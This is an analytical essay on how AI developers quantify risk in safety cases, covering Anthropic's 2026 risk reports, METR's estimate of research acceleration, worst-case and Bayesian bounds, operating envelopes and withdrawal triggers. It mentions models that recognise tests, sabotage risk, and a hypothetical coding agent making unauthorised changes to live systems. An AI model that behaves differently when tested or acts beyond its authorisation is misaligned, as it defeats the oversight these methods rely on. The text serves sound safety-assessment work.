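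Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its grade for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic also revised its view of chemical and biological risk after discovering that a classifier that screens for dangerous content had a gap for eleven months. The earlier view of chemical and biological risk had assumed a safeguard that was partly missing, an error that more tests of the model would not have corrected.

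The August report also contains something close to a formula for the expected harm from misalignment. Anthropic divides this harm into harm through eight listed pathways, harm that arises in other ways, and harm from misalignment that someone deliberately engineered. It splits the harm through listed pathways further and treats each part as a product of factors, most of which it grades in words. The division shows which claims matter most, but the grades leave the size of each product unclear. If three factors are each "low", their product is one in 1,000 if "low" means 10%, and one in a million if it means 1%. Anthropic also grades the harm through unlisted pathways "low", mainly arguing that it searched carefully for pathways and found no others.

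#### A point estimate next to a threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in its private report. The central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

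Both versions were compatible with a best estimate below two, but only the private one showed that the uncertainty extended past the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed low catastrophic risks but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

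A policy with a threshold therefore also needs a rule for uncertain estimates. If a company acts only when its best estimate reaches 2, it will often act late. It could instead act when the upper end of its range reaches 2, but this would cause some false alarms.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it promise evaluations with *external validity*, meaning that the results are a suitable guide to how the model behaves outside the test environment. The Code sets no numerical standard for this, such as a maximum difference between forecast and observed rates.

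Signatories must also build a *safety margin* into their criteria for accepting a risk. The margin should allow for later improvements in a model's capabilities, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, safeguards that people get around, and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. The Code again does not specify how large the margin should be, and signatories may express risk estimates in numbers or in words.

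Historical accuracy is the most useful item on that list because developers can measure it. For example, OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from real use by a median factor of about 1.5 and a maximum of about 21, so a twofold margin would have been enough for most categories but far too small for a few. Companies must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, which is a first step towards the operating envelopes described below.

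### A judged interval: METR's estimate of research acceleration

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a range based partly on judgment. METR's staff reviewed internal data for eleven weeks and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figures below, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Brinsa report, are based mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

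| Basis | Acceleration | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
| Other reasonable analyses of the index | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 (no stated probability) |

According to Brinsa, the 95% interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. It treats the choice of models and the assumed distribution of task difficulty as fixed. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the interval leaves out uncertainty that the data could not resolve.

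METR's judged range should cover everything that the 95% interval omits, yet it is only a little wider. Its upper end is 2.3 times its lower end, compared with 1.9 times for the 95% interval. The narrow range could be justified, because METR also used evidence that Anthropic later redacted, including most of what METR found most informative. But the team was not unanimous, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't check how METR weighed them.

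METR wrote that it would not be surprised by a rate nearer 1.3 or 3, which is a weaker claim than a confidence interval. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) labels the range "CI" (confidence interval). *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) summarises the finding as "around twice as quickly" and gives no range. Both summaries make the result look more certain than METR's own wording.

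METR's tentative guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration is even harder to check. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50%, reasoning that a company whose researchers work faster will also buy more computing power for their experiments. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times its earlier level with an 80% share, or 1.5 times with a 50% share. Measuring the total acceleration more precisely would not resolve the disagreement, which is about how to divide credit between AI and computing power when both increase together.

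#### What would show that the range is calibrated

Ranges set by judgment are *calibrated* if they contain the true value as often as their stated probabilities imply. METR gives no probability for its range, so nobody can check its calibration yet. If METR called it an 80% range, about eight in ten such ranges should contain the true value.

Scoring also requires an observable outcome. Nobody will ever observe the "true" acceleration in October 2026, but people can check what the estimate implies, such as how many points Anthropic's index should gain by April 2027. Before the scores exist, METR could publish a range for that gain, the probability that the gain will fall within it, and fixed rules for computing the index.

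A single success would prove little. An assessor whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time still has a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right, so a good record over ten judgments could easily be luck. With 20 judgments, the chance of getting at least 18 right is 3.5%. METR would need to make many assessments, at several companies, to build a record that long. In the meantime, it could test its staff on past questions with known answers, for example by giving them old internal data and asking for ranges on scores they haven't seen. Risk analysts already use questions of this kind to decide how much weight to give each expert.

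Other forecasts show why a record is needed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of an acceleration that large by November 2026 below 4%. Mowshowitz cites another forecaster who had expected an acceleration of 1.15 to 1.3 times. Either these forecasts were overconfident or METR's estimate is too high. The comparison can't show which, because both the forecasts and the estimate are judgments.

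### The worst-case bound

Several methods give a safety case something firmer than a judged range. The most cautious assumes that the model fails every time in conditions nobody tested. Let u be an upper bound on the failure rate in tested conditions, and q the share of use that falls outside them. The overall failure rate is then at most

(1 − q) × u + q

If 3,000 independent runs produced no failures, u is 0.1%. With q = 1%, the bound is 0.99 × 0.1% + 1%, or about 1.1%. Three million runs without a failure would lower u to 0.0001%, but the bound would still be just above 1%, because further testing of the same conditions cannot bring it below q.

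The developer can lower it by testing new conditions or blocking untested uses, which reduces q. The other way is to argue that the failure rate in untested conditions is at most some value v below 100%, which replaces the last term with q × v. With u = 0.1%, the bounds are:

| Untested share of use (q) | v = 100% | v = 10% | v = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.1% | 1.1% | 0.19% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.20% | 0.11% |
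| 0.1% | 0.20% | 0.11% | 0.10% |

Only the left-hand column requires no assumption about how the model behaves in untested conditions. Choosing v = 10% improves the bound in the middle row more than fivefold, but none of that improvement comes from the tests. A safety case should therefore state v next to the bound and give the reasons for choosing that value.

The bound holds however the model behaves in untested conditions, provided the developer can identify those conditions. An untested language or tool is easy to spot in usage data. But if use differs from testing in a way that nobody recorded, the developer will count it as tested and underestimate q. In the extreme case, where a model detects every test and no real use resembles one, q is 100% and the bound is useless.

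For catastrophic actions, a bound of 1.1% is far too high, but it shows that the safety of the release depends almost entirely on the assumption about v.

### Limits on how far use may differ from testing

The worst-case bound is pessimistic about conditions that resemble the tested ones. Reweighting gives a tighter bound if the test included every kind of task, only in different proportions from real use. Each result counts in proportion to

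w = share of this kind of task in use / share in the test

Suppose the 3,000 clean runs consisted of 2,700 short tasks and 300 long ones. If use has the same mix, the 95% upper bound is 0.1%. But the failure rate on long tasks could be as high as 3/300, or 1%, so if half of the tasks in use are long, the bound rises to 0.5%. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) worked out such bounds for industrial protection systems whose test mix differs from their operating mix.

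Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, show how much testing such a correction requires. They measure the mismatch between two mixes by the *chi-squared divergence*, which sums (share in use)²/(share in test) over all kinds of task and subtracts 1. In the example, the divergence is 0.5²/0.9 + 0.5²/0.1 − 1 = 1.8. The number of tests needed for a given precision grows roughly in proportion to 1 plus the divergence, so the evaluator needs about 2.8 times as many as if the two mixes matched.

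If a kind of task never appeared in the test, the formula divides by zero, so Wu and colleagues make overlap an explicit condition of their theorem. They prove that without any overlap between environments, the number of tests must grow in proportion to the number of environments, even if the evaluator only wants to know the failure rate in the worst environment.

A theorem sets a harder limit on claims that a model never breaks a rule. All of a model's errors can fall in a small set of inputs that nobody tried. For some classes of model, an evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs can't reliably tell perfect behaviour from behaviour with a few errors, even with more queries than it would take to describe the whole model. The theorem concerns the worst model in a class, so it doesn't imply that a particular language model has such errors. But ruling them out requires evidence besides test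 results, such as knowledge of the model's training or internal workings.

#### When the mix in use is unknown

Before a release, the developer rarely knows the exact mix of tasks the system will face, but may be able to limit how far it differs from the mix in the test. If no kind of task is more than Γ times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most Γ times the rate in the test. For example, if the test puts an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate and Γ is 3, the bound for use is 0.3%. Statisticians use similar limits to work out how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to overturn a medical finding.

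The developer can also work backwards from the largest acceptable rate. If that rate is 0.5%, the safety claim holds up to Γ = 5. For readers who think the mix could shift more than that, the test doesn't support the claim.

OpenAI's comparison gives a rough idea of realistic values of Γ. For GPT-5.4, changes in traffic alone could explain errors of at most about 2.5-fold, so Γ = 3 would have covered those errors in all 20 categories. But no limit on the mix of messages covers errors in the simulated software, which caused most of the largest misses. There would also be little basis for choosing Γ for a new type of product with new users.

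### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior, which few people can honestly specify. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the analysis uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the most pessimistic conclusion. Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and colleagues developed it for nuclear protection software and later applied it to driverless cars.

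The basic version needs one belief. An assessor is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and knows nothing else. In the worst case the failure rate is exactly one in 100,000 if the belief is right, and 100% if it is wrong. The probability of failure on the next use is then

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 ≈ 1%

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) examined this kind of reasoning in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The formula is the worst-case bound with the assessor's doubt replacing the untested share of use. A very strong claim about the failure rate adds little here, because the 1% doubt determines the result.

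Test results can reduce such doubt. Suppose an assessor believes with probability θ that a model never fails in a certain way, and 300 independent runs produce no failure. How confident can the assessor be that the failure rate is at most 1%? The most pessimistic prior puts all the remaining probability just above 1%, since a model with a much higher rate would probably have failed during the test. The confidence is then at least

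θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × 0.99^300)

This is 69% for θ = 10%, 95% for θ = 50%, and 99.5% for θ = 90%. With θ = 0, the method gives no confidence, however many runs are clean.

The method is more useful for predicting failures in further use. With θ = 50%, the chance that the next 300 runs are also clean is at least 83%, and the chance for the next 30,000 is at least 52%, whatever the rest of the prior is. A flat prior gave only 50% and 1%. The improvement comes from the belief that the system might be free of the fault. That belief is reasonable for a short program that engineers have verified line by line, but hard to defend for a language model. An assessor can instead state a 50% belief that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, and the confidence that it is at most 1% is then still 94%.

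All of these results describe further use in the tested conditions. To say anything about other conditions, the assessor has to add a belief that connects the two. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) study one such belief, that a new system is no worse than an old one with a good record. An assessor could hold a similar belief about the same model in a new setting. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the model fails no more often in untested conditions than in tested ones, and assumes that otherwise it always fails in untested conditions. With u = 0.1% and q = 1%, the overall probability of failure is at most 0.2%, about the same as for v = 10% in the table above.

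The calculation is sound, and it shows that the result depends on the 90% figure. Clean runs in tested conditions can't support it. Evidence for the figure would have to come from testing similar models and then observing them in new conditions.

### Doubts about the argument itself

A safety case can also fail because a step in its reasoning is wrong. In *Assurance 2.0*, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby, the writer must record every reason to doubt a claim, called a *defeater*. The writer must then refute each defeater, fix the problem or openly accept it as a residual doubt. "The model recognised the test" would be a defeater for most alignment results. The developer might answer it with measurements of the model's internal activity, but would then have to record doubts about those measurements too.

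METR's reviews of Anthropic use a similar approach without the formal notation. METR accepted the overall grade of "very low" for sabotage risk but listed the claims that were too weak to support it alone. The list, unlike the grade, lets readers see which piece of evidence would change the conclusion.

Some researchers also want to assign a probability to each step of a safety case. If an argument needs five claims to be true and each has a 95% chance, the conclusion has at least a 75% chance, because the five 5% chances of error add up to at most 25%. If the claims are independent, the figure is 77%. With 20 claims at 99% each, the minimum is 80%. Even if every step is convincing, the argument can therefore leave much more doubt than any sampling error in its tests.

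In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in an argument that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. They found it hard to produce defensible numbers, but the attempt helped them improve the argument. To make the estimates more reproducible, they had language models play a panel of experts who revise their estimates over several rounds. Agreement in such a panel shows only that the procedure is repeatable, because the simulated experts may share an error.

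Graydon and Holloway (2017) reviewed proposals for calculating confidence in safety arguments across engineering. They showed that the techniques could give implausible results and found little evidence that any of them worked in practice. Structured doubts are therefore more useful for finding weak points in a safety argument than for calculating a final probability.

### Operating envelopes and triggers for withdrawal

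A developer can also restrict use to what it has tested. An *operating envelope* is the set of conditions a safety case covers, such as permitted tools, languages, users, levels of access and lengths of task. Makers of driverless cars do something similar when they limit a car to certain roads and weather.

Anthropic applied a related idea to new models in 2025, when it argued that its assessment of sabotage risk would also apply to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Staff can use a scope set in advance to decide when they need a new assessment, but only if they can check whether a new model falls within it using measurements that don't depend on the old conclusion.

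The envelope should include the safeguards. The eleven-month classifier gap put Anthropic's models outside the conditions its earlier assessment had assumed, and nobody noticed at the time. The envelope should also include a date. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report described the situation on 15 July. A month's delay matters when companies replace models every few months.

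After release, the developer can measure q directly. If staff read 1,000 random conversations and find none outside the envelope, the 95% upper bound on q is 0.3%. With u = 0.1%, the worst-case bound falls to 0.4%. More testing inside the envelope could not lower it that far. Staff only need to recognise unusual conditions, which are often easier to see than failures.

Monitoring for failures limits how long a mistake can continue. If monitors detect a share s of failures and the developer withdraws the model after the first detection, an average of 1/s failures will have occurred by then. If s is 50%, the average is two failures, with a 95% probability of no more than five. If s is 10%, the average is ten, with a 95% probability of no more than 29. The actual numbers would be higher, because detection and withdrawal take time.

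These numbers may be acceptable for a coding agent that sometimes deletes backed-up files, but not for help with a biological weapon, where one failure may be too many. For reversible harms, a developer can start with few users and expand as evidence accumulates. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) analysed this approach for driverless cars using conservative Bayesian inference and found it sound under the right conditions. One difficulty is that early use must resemble later use, and a model that behaves well with 1,000 selected customers has not been tested with people who will try to misuse it.

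A trigger is credible only if it is specific and someone has to act on it. "The developer will disable file access within an hour if more than 2% of a day's sessions use an unlisted tool" is a trigger, but "Anthropic will continue to monitor" would not be. Outsiders could later check whether the developer kept to the file-access commitment.

### Should anyone put a probability on untested conditions?

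Supporters of numerical estimates argue that a decision to release a model implies a judgment about the probability of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as the release is good, the release makes sense only if the chance of a catastrophe is below one in 10,000. A developer who writes "very low" has made the same judgment but in a form that is harder for others to dispute. People also interpret such words differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very unlikely" as anything up to 10%, and few people would release a product with a 10% chance of catastrophe.

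Readers can also score a numerical estimate against later events. Forecasters who gave a large acceleration a probability under 4% have had to explain themselves and revise their models. Anthropic's February grade of "very low" for automated research can't be shown wrong in the same way, because almost any later event short of a catastrophe is compatible with it.

Opponents reply that no sample supports such a probability, so two careful people can differ by a factor of 1,000 without either making a mistake. Once the number is printed, people repeat it without its caveats, as happened when METR's range became a "CI". A developer that needs a probability below one in 10,000 to justify a release also has an incentive to find one. For Barnett and Thiergart, an unjustified assumption is a reason to stop, and assigning it a probability could make the safety case look stronger than it is.

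The disagreement matters less for failures that happen often. Developers release several models a year, so a probability of such a failure in the next release can be based on past forecast errors, and readers can score it against the outcome. Leaving it out would discard useful information.

For catastrophes, no such record will exist in time, and the objections are much stronger. A developer can instead publish the break-even value, the failure rate in untested conditions above which the release would be unacceptable. In the earlier example with u = 0.1% and q = 1%, an overall limit of 0.2% gives a break-even value for v of about 10%. Readers can compare that figure with their own judgment. If the developer also gives its own estimate, it should name the people who made it, describe their record and keep the estimate out of any confidence interval.

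### A specimen statement

The following statement concerns an invented coding agent and one type of failure, an unauthorised change to a customer's live system.

> This statement covers the agent on 1 December, with the listed tools and with approval required before it deploys code. It expires on 1 March or when the developer updates the model. The developer drew 3,000 tasks at random from October's logs and ran each once in a simulator. Reviewers read every run and found no unauthorised change, so the measured 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. This bound applies to October's mix of tasks in the simulator and assumes that reviewers missed nothing. Over the past year, no type of task became more than three times as common within three months. If that remains true, and the agent behaves on live systems as it does in the simulator, which the developer has not yet checked, the modelled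 bound for covered use is 0.3%. The developer assumes that about 1% of use will fall outside the tested conditions, mostly because customers connect their own tools. It has no test results for this use. If the agent failed every time there, the overall rate could reach 1.3%. Three named reviewers give an 80% probability that the agent's failure rate there would be between 0.1% and 20%. Five of their eight earlier 80% ranges contained the rate later observed. The developer has not combined this judgment with the measured bound. It will check 1,000 random sessions each week and disable customers' own tools within a day if more than 20 of those sessions fall outside the tested conditions. It will suspend the agent after one confirmed unauthorised change.
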